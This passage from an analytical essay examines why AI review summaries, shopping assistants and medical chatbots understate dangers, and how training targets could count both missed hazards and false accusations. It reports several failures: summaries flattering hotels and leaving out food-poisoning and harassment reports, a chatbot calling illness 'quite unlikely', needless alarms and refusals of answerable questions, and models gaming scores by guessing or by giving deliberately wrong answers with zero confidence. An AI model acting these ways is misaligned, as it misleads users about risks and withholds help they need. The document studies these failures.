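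OptimismBench can better detect a general habit of this kind, since a model trained to be mild about real companies might be mild about fictional ones too. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are all based in California and face the same defamation law, while their models' scores range from −7.7 to +13.1. Anthropic's models have both positive and negative scores, with Haiku 4.5 at +6.1. Mistral Large, from France, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from China, score +12.2 and +10.3, close to GPT-5.4. Something other than national law must explain most of this variation. This is only modest evidence against the liability hypothesis, because the score is a poor measure of optimism.

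The summaries fit a general tendency to flatten opinions, which has nothing to do with lawsuits. The models in Alessa and colleagues' study toned down both praise and criticism, but a developer worried about angry manufacturers would have a legal reason to tone down only the criticism. Legal caution may explain some of the softened criticism and poor summarising the rest of the softening, but a tendency to flatten opinions accounts for all of it with a single cause.

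Gemini's refusals to discuss politicians, who might sue, look more like legal caution, but Google may have had other motives. American politicians have to prove actual malice to win a defamation case, so a filter built around defamation law should be stricter about British or German politicians. But Gemini often refused questions about both Americans and people from other developed countries. Google may have been more concerned about elections, or about what powerful politicians could do to the company. Government pressure more likely explains why two Russian models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Comparing refusals about living and dead politicians would help separate these motives, because the dead generally can't be defamed under American or English law.

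Another possible cause is flattery. Cho and Koshiyama tested this by varying whether a scenario concerned a stranger, the user or the user's friend, and the scores changed by less than two points. Flattery is therefore unlikely to explain those scores. But the scenarios involved mild subjects, such as an exam or a clothing store, and a model might answer differently if the user had already paid for a hotel.

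Finke and Casper offer three explanations for partiality. A company might have deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation, or done so by accident, for instance by including its employees' writing in the training data. A model might also have developed the goal of protecting its developer without anyone intending it. Finke and Casper can't distinguish between these explanations with their data, and similar ones could apply to softness towards outsiders.

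Betley and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of a name, but every version of their investment question named some company. None of the five teams gave a model the same bad news about a named party and an anonymous one. That comparison would bear most directly on liability, because a party that nobody can identify can't sue for defamation.

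## Audits of AI summaries and assistants in public use

Tripadvisor puts an AI-written summary above the guest reviews of many hotels. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared the summaries with the reviews for 905 hotels in 21 large American cities. In November 2025 they collected the summaries and 96,630 reviews from the previous twelve months. They scored each text's sentiment from −1 (entirely negative) to +1 (entirely positive). The reviews averaged 0.71 and the summaries 0.94.

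The gap was wider for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. It reached about 0.45 for low-quality hotels, peaked at 2.5 to 3 stars and shrank towards zero at five stars. The summaries also varied less than the reviews, which made good and mediocre hotels look more alike. Quan and Shen suggest that training for helpfulness and safety makes models tend to write positively, and that this tendency has more influence when a model has few reviews to work from. The wider gap for hotels with few reviews fits that explanation, but Quan and Shen had no information about how Tripadvisor's model was trained.

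David Holtz of Columbia Business School, who was also a paid part-time researcher at OpenAI, discussed the study at a Federal Trade Commission conference. In his slides, *Generative AI as a market intermediary* (Holtz, 2026), he asked whether the result would hold if sentiment were measured in other ways. He also thought data from one website and one summariser could not support a claim about AI systems in general.

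### Whether the sentiment score exaggerates the gap

Quan and Shen used VADER, a program with a dictionary that gives emotive words positive or negative values. VADER adds up the values in a text, adjusts for words such as "very" and "not", and converts the total S into a score. The formula appears in the source code by Hutto, Klein and colleagues:

score = S / √(S² + 15).

If each word of praise is worth 2 points and each word of criticism −2, a review with three words of praise and one of criticism totals 4 and scores 0.72. A text three times as long with the same mixture totals 12 and scores 0.95. Length alone can therefore produce a gap as big as the one Quan and Shen found.

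VADER's *About the Scoring* recommends the score for measuring the sentiment of "a given sentence", and *Features and Updates* mentions an example that first splits longer texts into sentences. Quan and Shen probably scored each summary whole, because a single sentence would need more than five such words of praise to reach 0.94. But many Tripadvisor reviews are longer than the summary above them, so length could also have narrowed the gap.

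Comparing one summary with an average of many reviews creates a bigger problem. In an invented example, every happy guest writes a review that scores 0.9 and every unhappy guest writes one that scores −0.6. The summary contains ten emotive words, with praise and criticism in the same proportion as happy and unhappy guests.

| Guests | Average review score | Score of a proportionate summary | Gap |
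|---|---|---|---|
| All happy | 0.90 | 0.98 | +0.08 |
| 90% happy, 10% unhappy | 0.75 | 0.97 | +0.22 |
| 60% happy, 40% unhappy | 0.30 | 0.72 | +0.42 |

These summaries are perfectly fair, yet the gaps look much like the real ones, including the wider gap for mediocre hotels. Praise and criticism cancel out inside a summary before VADER applies its formula, and any remaining praise pushes the score close to 1.

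The effect of polished writing on the score is harder to predict. VADER raises the score of a positive text for exclamation marks and capital letters, which delighted guests probably use more than an AI summary does. It also halves the value of words before "but" and multiplies the value of words after it by 1.5, so a summary that puts the complaint first scores higher than one that puts it last. Replacing "filthy" with "inconsistent" probably raises the score too, but that rise would reflect real softening.

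Much of the 0.23 gap could therefore come from the way VADER works. The arithmetic doesn't readily explain why the gap was wider for hotels with few reviews, so some real bias may remain. Hotels that most guests dislike would be a good test. If 70% of the guests in the invented example were unhappy, a fair summary would score well below the average review, but a model with a strong positivity bias would still score above it. Such hotels are probably rare in Quan and Shen's data, where the average rating was 4.3 stars.

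Tone can't reveal a missing hazard in any case, so somebody has to read the reviews.

### The Which? investigation

In July 2026 the British consumer organisation Which? published an investigation of Tripadvisor's AI tools. Its main example was the Riu Palace Santa Maria, a five-star resort in Cape Verde. According to the press release, *Tripadvisor AI tool gives glowing reviews to dangerous hotels*, Tripadvisor's summary called the resort's cleanliness "spotless" and mentioned restaurants that "earn rave reviews".

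In March, Which? found 102 mentions of food poisoning in the guest reviews, though it cautions that this doesn't mean 102 guests were ill. But 32 guests posted one- or two-star reviews between December 2025 and April 2026, and 14 of them said someone in their party had become seriously ill. One guest reported raw chicken, and another posted photographs of flies and birds in the buffet food. At least 412 holidaymakers have joined a group legal action over illness after staying there, and Which? says seven deaths have been reported since 2023. RIU, the hotel company, replied that its Cape Verde hotels follow the strictest international hygiene standards and that outside consultants certify them.

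Which? also asked Ollie, Tripadvisor's trip-planning chatbot, about the risk of food poisoning at the resort. Ollie called this "quite unlikely" and praised the resort's reputation for hygiene. Tripadvisor said it was still developing the chatbot and was looking into cases where Ollie had used reviews of the wrong property. Ollie seemed to confuse another hotel that Which? asked about with a different one. If it made the same mistake here, its answer may have been accurate for a different hotel.

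Legal caution is an unlikely reason for this answer. A poisoned traveller has a better legal claim if the chatbot falsely assured them of safety than if it said nothing, so a company worried about lawsuits would have trained its chatbot to decline the question.

The investigation found similar problems elsewhere:

- At Garza Blanca in Cancún, several guests, including a wedding party, reported falling ill. The summary described "immaculate cleanliness".
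- At the Occidental Caribe in the Dominican Republic, a guest said that half of her 68-person wedding party fell ill. The summary mentioned only "inconsistent" cleanliness and "maintenance issues".
- At Kaia Coracesium in Turkey, several guests reported sexual harassment by male staff, and two said that an employee had followed their daughters to ask for their social media details. The summary described the service as "friendly", with "lapses" that "a few" guests had noted.

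Which? thinks the word "lapses" shows that Tripadvisor's system had identified the harassment and played it down, but the word could equally refer to other guests' complaints about slow service.

Tripadvisor rejected the premise of the investigation. It said that its summaries are snapshots of many reviews and don't replace them, that users can click through to the reviews behind each point, and that it hasn't hidden any review. It also said its system automatically removes the AI summary from any listing where travellers warn of serious incidents "such as death, drugging or sexual assault".

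Removing a summary is better than publishing a reassuring one, because travellers then have to read the reviews. But the rule did not remove the Riu Palace summary, even though one guest had written that the resort had the "potential to take lives". The rule also handles dangers just below its cut-off badly, since a listing with dozens of reports of food poisoning can keep a summary that doesn't mention them, even though a report of drugging would have removed it.

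### Google's plainer warning

Which? also searched Google for the Riu Palace, and the AI Overview warned of "potential for illness". When Which? added the name of the island, Sal, to the search, the overview also mentioned recent outbreaks of shigella and parasites, and concerns about birds near the buffet. For the Britannia International hotel in London, Google's overview mentioned "filthy" conditions and "horrendous" service, while Tripadvisor's summary said guests often praised the clean rooms.

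Google's answers were not milder than Tripadvisor's, which counts against the idea that exposure to defamation suits is the main reason AI products soften bad news. Robby Starbuck and the solar company Wolf River Electric were already suing Google over false accusations by its AI. The result also counts against the economic theory's prediction that companies with the most to lose will be the most silent, because Google is much richer than Tripadvisor. Commercial ties don't obviously explain the difference either, because both companies earn money from hotel advertising.

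The liability hypothesis could still be true if developers are more cautious about poorly documented accusations. Google's overviews can draw on the whole web, including news reports of the outbreaks and the legal action, and a developer takes less legal risk when it repeats a well-documented accusation. Tripadvisor's summaries draw on its own reviews, which are weaker evidence. So Google may have given a plainer warning because it had better sources, and might have been as mild as Tripadvisor if it had only anonymous complaints.

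Google's AI Overviews, which gave the good warning about the Riu Palace, also wrongly tied a Munich publisher to subscription traps. The warning may therefore partly reflect a low threshold for reporting problems.

Which? chose these hotels because their summaries clashed with their reviews, rather than at random. Its findings show that Tripadvisor's summaries can omit serious dangers, but not how often they do. The published comparison with Google covers only two hotels, and one of Google's answers changed substantially when the search included an extra word.

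### How counting common themes loses a rare danger

Tripadvisor gave Which? a simpler explanation for the omissions. Its system identifies the most common themes in the past year's reviews and briefly summarises them, counting every review equally whatever its star rating. Tripadvisor acknowledged that "serious but relatively rare" problems, such as a small number of reports of illness, might not qualify as a dominant theme.

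Amazon's summaries of product reviews work in a similar way, and Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, describe the process in more detail. Applied to a hotel with 400 reviews, 30 of which report food poisoning, it would go roughly like this:

1. One program finds the subjects that reviewers mention most often. The staff come up in 220 reviews, the location in 180, the food in 150 and the pool in 140. Illness comes up in only 30, so it doesn't make the list.
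2. A second program sorts the comments on each subject into positive and negative. All 30 of the sick guests mention the food, and the program counts them as complaints about it. The other 120 guests who mention the food enjoyed it.
3. The system combines these labels into one verdict per subject. Since 80% of the comments on food are positive, the verdict on food is positive.
4. A small language model writes a paragraph from the list of subjects and verdicts. It says that guests love the food.

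The program drops the warning at two steps, first because too few guests mention illness, and then because satisfied diners outnumber the sick ones. It may also fail to recognise that guests who write "ill", "vomiting" and "hospital" are describing the same problem. No step involves a lawyer or a preference for good news, and a rare compliment would be dropped in the same way.

In this example, one reviewer in thirteen got sick, which most travellers would want to know. A star rating has a similar weakness, but readers don't expect it to describe the kitchen. A paragraph about the food suggests that someone has considered what guests wrote about it.

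According to the trade publication PhocusWire, GetYourGuide's review summaries always include the most common criticism of a tour, and Booking.com summarises a property only if it has at least 15 written reviews from the past three years. GetYourGuide's rule could still leave out a rare danger in favour of a common complaint, such as the tour being too long. Juanjo Rodriguez of the hotel data company Lighthouse told PhocusWire that guests want to know how hotels differ, but models pick out what reviews have in common.

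Google also uses themes, and told PhocusWire that it won't generate a review summary on Google Maps unless it finds a consistent one. A Maps summary and an AI Overview of the same hotel are useful to compare because they come from one company with one set of legal risks. If the Maps summary omitted an outbreak that the overview mentioned, the cause would more likely be the product's design or sources than fear of being sued.

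Theme counting doesn't explain everything Which? found. If complaints about filth at the Britannia were as common as Google's overview suggests, Tripadvisor's summary should have listed filth as a separate theme. However, Which? did not publish a count of those reviews, and Google's harsh description was partly about the whole Britannia chain. Theme counting also can't explain Ollie's answer to a direct question about food poisoning.

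### Fake reviews in Amazon's summaries

A system that looks for common themes also gives extra weight to people who write alike. Zhai and Ching argue that this favours fake reviews, because paid reviewers may know little about a product and tend to praise the same general merits. A genuine customer is more likely to describe something specific, such as a charger that melted on the third night.

Zhai and Ching first examined an archive of Amazon reviews in which earlier researchers had identified likely fakes. Fake reviews averaged 61 words and genuine ones 45. The fakes were also more positive and more similar to one another. When they grouped the reviews by theme, 50% of the fakes fell into a common theme, compared with 42% of genuine reviews and 44% of genuine five-star reviews. Standard programs for this kind of grouping discard reviews that don't fit a group, so they might discard an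 unusual safety report.

Next they looked at Amazon's own summaries for 16,921 products. For each product, they added up how many reviews mentioned each of Amazon's keywords and divided the total by the number of reviews. The ratio was 0.74 for products that the review-checking site RateBud graded as less credible and 0.40 for the rest. These figures aren't exactly shares of reviews, because a review that mentions two keywords counts twice. The less credible products also had more positive summaries than their star ratings would predict.

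Nobody can be certain which reviews are fake, and suspicious products differ from others in many ways. Zhai and Ching therefore repeated the comparison for expensive products, where fake reviews cost sellers more because they usually refund the reviewer's purchase. Products sold by Amazon itself, which rarely buys fake reviews, normally had a lower ratio than products from other sellers. This difference disappeared among expensive products, which is what we would expect if fake reviews had caused it.

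After Amazon introduced AI review summaries, products likely to have fake reviews rose by around 20% in the sales rankings, while products sold by Amazon fell by around 10%. Other changes in the market may have contributed. Zhai and Ching measured tone and sales, not safety warnings, but a seller could also use fake reviews to hide complaints about a charger that melts, and fear of defamation suits would play no part in that.

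### Dangerous products and fraudulent shops

Consumer groups have also found chatbots recommending unsafe products. When Which? asked ChatGPT for five child car seats under £300, the list included a Joie seat that the group had flagged in a safety alert after poor results in a frontal crash test. The seat had passed the official test, which uses lower speeds and forces, so ChatGPT did not contradict a regulator. In Australia, CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* reported that ChatGPT and Meta AI had suggested some products that CHOICE had found unsafe or poor. Both organisations sell product advice, so they have an interest in showing that chatbots are worse. No public audit seems to have measured how often assistants recommend officially recalled products.

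Podqi, a company with a commercial interest in the problem of fraudulent shops, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included one, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and only 9% warned the shopper away.

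The models missed these hazards most likely because they failed to recognise the sites as fake. The operator of a fake Birkenstock shop is very unlikely to sue OpenAI for defamation, because a lawsuit would expose the fraud. The results therefore give some idea of how often an assistant can miss a danger when fear of a lawsuit has little or nothing to do with it.

### Missed medical emergencies

A model can tell a patient to go to hospital without accusing anyone, so defamation law can't explain why it fails to do so. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public medical guidance. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying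 at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, and going to an emergency department at once.

ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, or 52%. The 64 answers came from only four written cases, which covered a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In some of these answers, ChatGPT Health identified an early sign of failing breathing but still advised waiting. It made no such errors in a separate set of 128 answers about textbook emergencies, such as strokes.

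The 52% figure also depends on how the researchers asked. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the standard versions of the same four cases to six general models. The models chose too little urgency 17% of the time when they had to pick a letter from A to D, as in the original test, and 50% of the time when they answered in free text. But every free-text error was advice to see a doctor the same day, which the graders counted as the 24–48 hour option. Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a certain sign appeared, and a test with only one message leaves no way to follow up on that.

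Requiring a model to choose a letter can also make it look worse. In another experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised an asthma emergency in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 where it had to choose a letter. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results don't overturn Ramaswamy's, but the results do make a single headline rate hard to trust.

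A July 2026 test of consumer chatbots found lower rates. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 of which described emergencies. Doctors graded the free-text answers without knowing which model wrote them, and found that ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency of 8% of the emergencies, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. A Japanese test, *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, also found that a general model repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action for dangerous symptoms.

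Chatbots also leave out routine safety information. *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses* checked answers about sedation for medical procedures against a list of essential points, such as fasting beforehand and the warning signs that require medical attention. The average answer omitted 75% of them. A short answer to a narrow question would miss most of such a list, so the figure partly reflects brevity. Fear of a defamation suit can't explain leaving out a reminder to fast before sedation, because the reminder harms nobody's reputation.

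### Needless alarms and refusals

Models often overstate danger rather than understate it. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots from eight developers on 112 written psychiatric cases, a quarter of which were emergencies. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 5.5% of the emergencies. Of their 786 errors, 763 were overestimates, which made up about 61% of the answers on non-emergency cases. No chatbot underestimated the urgency of a non-emergency case.

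| Test | Emergencies given too little urgency | Cases given too much urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health | 52% | 65% of cases suitable for home care |
| Xiao and colleagues, three chatbots | 8% to 22% | 5% to 7% of all questions |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, 15 chatbots | 5.5% | About 61% of non-emergencies |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different illnesses, scales and scoring rules. Clinicians also disagree with each other, and pairs who rated the psychiatric cases chose the same urgency level only 63% of the time.

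ChatGPT Health's errors tended towards the middle of the urgency scale. It rated emergencies too low and minor complaints too high, although it mostly overrated minor complaints by one level and sent none of them to an emergency department. Laboratory tests of summaries found a similar tendency to flatten strong opinions. Neither fear of defamation suits nor fear of injury suits would produce errors in both directions.

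The psychiatric results fit the prediction that developers who fear injury lawsuits will build models that exaggerate medical risks. But chatbots from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral also erred towards urgency, even though Chinese and French developers work under different laws from American ones. A simpler explanation is that the models learned from medical writing, which treats missing a suicidal patient as far worse than arranging an unnecessary appointment.

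Some excess caution is also a sensible response to missing information. For a patient with a mild sore throat, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 81% of its answers when given only the symptoms, and in none when the case included a negative strep test and a normal blood count. A doctor who heard only the symptoms over the telephone might also want to see the patient.

Other warnings seem to appear in the wrong cases. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to users at risk of suicide, but the banner appeared more reliably for people who had not thought of a method than for those who had. In one test case, a man had considered taking pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the case contained only his symptoms, and in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which do not indicate whether he is suicidal. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical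 School, who was not involved in the test, says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* that models are least safe where judgement separates "missed emergencies from needless alarm".

Smaller and older studies also found false alarms. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one. But both chatbots were too cautious about a kidney infection that the symptom checker handled correctly. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports that 8% to 29% of assessments were too urgent and 2% to 17% were not urgent enough. In one of the reviewed studies, 60% of people who received overly urgent advice intended to follow it. False alarms therefore waste patients' time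 and money, and crowd clinics that other people need.

A chatbot can withhold useful information by refusing to answer, even if it raises no false alarm. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, researchers put patients' questions about cancer pills to Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, asking each question three times. Both gave highly accurate answers, but Gemini sometimes refused one, two or all three of the identical requests. A patient who got a refusal would have learned nothing about her medicine, though she would have known to ask someone else.

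Needless warnings about businesses have received much less attention. Which? looked for dangerous hotels with flattering summaries, and Podqi counted fraudulent shops that chatbots failed to flag. Neither reported how often the same AI tools wrongly criticise an honest business. *ShoppingComp* (2025), a benchmark for shopping assistants, gives a model safety credit for addressing a hidden danger in the user's question, so a model that attached a warning to every product could still score well on safety.

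Tripadvisor's rule for removing summaries might also produce false alarms. If one report of drugging is enough to trigger it, a competitor could invent one to get the summary removed from an innocent hotel's page. The hotel would lose some favourable publicity, but Tripadvisor would not have accused it of anything.

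## Training targets that count both kinds of error

A test that counts only missed hazards favours a model that warns about everything, and a test that counts only false accusations favours one that never warns. The same flaw is worse in a training target, because post-training changes the model until it does what the target rewards.

Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 hotels with contaminated kitchens and 100 with clean ones. Model A warns about 60 of the contaminated hotels and 2 of the clean ones. Model B warns about 90 of the contaminated hotels and 8 of the clean ones. The table gives each model's total penalty under three ways of counting errors, and the last column is for a model that never warns.

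| What each error costs | Model A | Model B | Never warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation 1, missed hazard 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| False accusation 10, missed hazard 1 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| False accusation 1, missed hazard 4 | 162 | 48 | 400 |

The silent model scores better if the training target counts only false accusations. If the target also counts missed hazards, model B scores better whenever a false accusation has less than five times the weight of a missed hazard.

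Model B is worth keeping even if a false accusation counts ten times as much as a missed contaminated hotel. Its developer could raise the amount of evidence required for a report until the model falsely accused only 2 clean hotels, as model A does. On the bell-curve assumption from the newspaper example, it would still catch about 74 of the contaminated ones, for a weighted error total of about 46 against model A's 60. Model B is better at telling dangerous hotels from safe ones, and only its reporting threshold was wrong for that weighting. A developer that trains and tests detection and the threshold together can't tell that only the threshold needs changing.

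### Weighting the decision, not the belief

A developer worried about false accusations might build that worry into the score that trains the model's probability estimates. As before, p is the probability that the kitchen is contaminated. Let q be the probability the model reports. Under squared error, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the kitchen turns out to be contaminated and q² if it turns out to be clean. Suppose the developer multiplies the first penalty by w₁ and the second by w₀. The expected penalty is then

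w₁p(1 − q)² + w₀(1 − p)q².

The best report is the value of q at which the slope of this expression is zero:

−2w₁p(1 − q) + 2w₀(1 − p)q = 0,

which gives

q = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

If w₁ and w₀ are equal, q equals p and the model does best by reporting what the evidence supports. With w₀ = 4 and w₁ = 1, it does best by understating every danger:

| Probability on the evidence | Report that scores best |
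|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 |

A traveller who asked about a hotel with an even chance of contamination would hear that the chance was one in five. The developer may also count the same penalty twice. Weighting a false warning four times as heavily as a missed danger implies a reporting threshold of 0.8, but if the developer applies that threshold to the distorted reports, the model will warn only when the true probability exceeds 0.94.

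Someone who knew the weights could convert the reports back, but nobody knows the weights when they come from raters who dislike harsh answers.

A proper scoring rule avoids the distortion because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. One example is unweighted squared error, known as the Brier score. It also penalises understatement and overstatement equally, since if the true belief is p, reporting q raises the expected penalty by (q − p)². Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, built some proper rules that penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. The small models they trained mostly leaned in the predicted direction.

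Once the model has an unbiased estimate, a separate rule can decide what to tell the user by comparing that estimate with the threshold from the earlier formula. The threshold is 0.20 if a missed hazard does four times as much harm as a false accusation. Changing it doesn't require retraining the model, so a tour operator that houses elderly guests could choose a lower threshold than a backpacker would.

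### Why models guess, and why penalties can silence them

Most research on this problem concerns factual questions, where a model can answer or admit that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore loses nothing by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper scored answers this way.

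They propose stating a confidence target t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a target of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.)

In the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. They had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This precaution lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so adopting it would have hurt Google's standing on an ordinary leaderboard. When each question came with a stated one-point penalty for mistakes, the precaution raised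 Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, and would have scored higher by answering nothing.

The scheme doesn't transfer directly to hazards. Answering "I don't know" in a quiz does no harm, but a traveller who gets that reply may still eat at the contaminated hotel. With a 75% confidence target, a model that estimated a 50% chance of contamination would abstain, and the traveller wouldn't learn that the risk was so high.

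Penalties for mistakes can also teach a model to refuse questions it could answer. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on a mix of easy and hard questions. A wrong answer lost points, a refusal scored zero, and the mix was hard enough that answering every question lost points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering a set of 500 easy questions fell from 100% to under 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of them right.

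The hard questions had caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues switched off the reward signal from those questions, the model went on answering the easy ones. Its willingness to answer was partly shared across easy and hard questions, so each penalty on a hard question also made it more likely to refuse an easy one. During the collapse, its average score rose towards zero, which a developer could mistake for progress. A larger Qwen model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

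This matters for the liability hypothesis because it describes how a limited precaution could unintentionally suppress true warnings. If raters penalised a hotel assistant for accusing hotels on ambiguous evidence, the assistant might also stop mentioning confirmed outbreaks. However, Che and colleagues made their model choose between answering and refusing at the first word, and nobody has tested whether ordinary prose answers collapse in the same way.

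### Training a model to report how sure it is

Che and colleagues address this by removing refusal from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence. The developer trains that confidence with a proper scoring rule and applies a threshold to it only when people use the product. With this method, the share of answerable questions on which the small model's confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they have not shown that confidence expressed in words would improve as much.

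In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to state its confidence in its answers. They gave it one point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence. The questions required the model to combine facts from several documents, some of which the researchers had removed so that the evidence was sometimes insufficient. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, was 0.37 under ordinary training and 0.03 under theirs. Accuracy was 63.0% under ordinary training and 62.1% under theirs. On six sets of questions unlike those in training, their calibration error was 0.21, less than half the figure for ordinary training but still large. A model trained on trivia may therefore not be well calibrated about hotels. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward and adds the confidence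 the model expresses while reasoning.

The point for a correct answer is essential. When Tan and colleagues removed it, their model's accuracy fell almost to zero, because a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero is perfectly calibrated. When they kept the point but doubled the weight on calibration, accuracy fell proportionally more on difficult questions, from 21% to 10% on the hardest group and from 63% to 53% on the easiest.

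A hotel assistant can't change whether a kitchen is contaminated, but if it could choose which claims to rate, it could also inflate its score by choosing easy ones. It would earn a perfect score for stating with complete confidence that a hotel has a pool. The developer should therefore set the questions in advance and ask, for every hotel, whether there is evidence of illness, crime or fire risk.

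A single model can also learn to follow a confidence target in its instructions, although the first attempt failed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put the target and the penalty into every prompt, but the model's error rate stayed about the same whatever the target was. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this kind of failure to a routine step in a common training method. The software generates several answers to each question, subtracts the average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation. If half the answers are wrong and half are abstentions, the results are −1 and +1 whether the penalty for a mistake was 1 point or 9. In the same way, a developer could set the penalty for a missed hazard at four times the penalty for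 a false accusation and not notice that the software had discarded that ratio. The 2025 paper names a different training method as its default, so the explanation may fit He and colleagues' reproduction of the failure better than the original.

After He and colleagues removed that step and scaled down the largest penalties, their model abstained more often as the target rose. It abstained on 19% of questions at a 10% target and 49% at a 90% target, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, nine points short of the higher target. The model learned to abstain without the collapse that Che and colleagues observed, perhaps because its training mixed strict targets with lenient ones.

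### Scoring what the answer includes and what it leaves out

A model can make a good estimate and still write a bad answer, so the developer also has to grade the text that users read. Checking that every claim has support in the sources would prevent many false accusations, but on its own it is another one-sided target because it doesn't penalize leaving out a danger. A summary of a contaminated hotel could say only that "guests enjoy the pool and the breakfast terrace" and get a perfect score, because the reviews fully support that claim.

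To catch omissions, the grader needs a list of hazards before it sees the answer. A person or a separate model would read all the reviews and record each reported danger, the number of independent reports, the passages that describe it, and any evidence against it, such as a reply from the hotel. The grader would then check whether each claim in the answer has support and whether each well-supported hazard appears in the answer. Omitting one would count as an error unless there was a good reason, such as the user having asked only about parking.

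The target should favour statements that say where an accusation comes from. "Guests reported illness; the hotel disputes it" should score higher than "the kitchen makes guests ill", even if an inspector later finds contamination, because the sources available at the time supported only the first. A vague attribution such as "some guests had issues" should lose points because it doesn't tell the reader how many guests complained or how serious their problems were.

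Severity should determine how heavily training penalizes an omission. Suppose 90 of 400 reviews complain of noise, 30 report food poisoning and one reports that a guest was drugged. A system that ranks subjects by frequency puts noise first and may drop the other two. If a noisy night counts as 1, food poisoning as 20 and drugging as 200, the totals are 90, 600 and 200, and noise comes last. Frequency still matters as evidence, since thirty independent reports are more believable than one.

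A more severe danger does not automatically lower the reporting threshold, because a false accusation also does more harm when it is more serious. A hotel falsely accused of drugging its guests loses far more than one falsely accused of having thin walls. If the harm from a false accusation and the harm from a missed danger grow by the same factor, the threshold stays the same, but the developer has more reason to gather better evidence. Kalai and colleagues note that the harm from an error depends on its context: inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than misstating an elevator's capacity limit, and overstating that limit is especially dangerous. They also concede that such harms are difficult to assess.

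Developers can also weight the training of beliefs by severity, provided the weight is the same for either outcome. If a developer multiplies the whole Brier score by 20 for every question about food poisoning, the best report is still p, and the model learns more from those questions. The earlier derivation produced a distortion because its weight depended on the outcome.

A model should get full credit for abstaining only when the evidence is thin. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models to answer from supplied documents, aims to discourage unnecessary abstention as well as wrong answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) bases the credit for abstaining on how often an earlier version of the model got the question right, and reduces it when the model refuses too many questions overall. For hazards, the credit should depend on the sources instead, because otherwise a model that was bad at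 reading reviews would be rewarded for saying nothing about them. The size of the credit also matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

Developers can make suitable training cases by deleting evidence, much as Damani and colleagues removed documents. For example, they could take a case about a hotel with thirty detailed reports of illness and make a second version with only one vague complaint. A model that abstains on both versions has learned to avoid the subject rather than judge the evidence, since the evidence justifies abstaining only on the second.

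### The hotel answer, graded

Suppose the traveller asks whether the hotel is safe. The assistant finds 400 reviews from the past year, 30 of which report vomiting or food poisoning, mostly after meals at the buffet. The hotel has replied that its food was not the cause. There is no inspection report.

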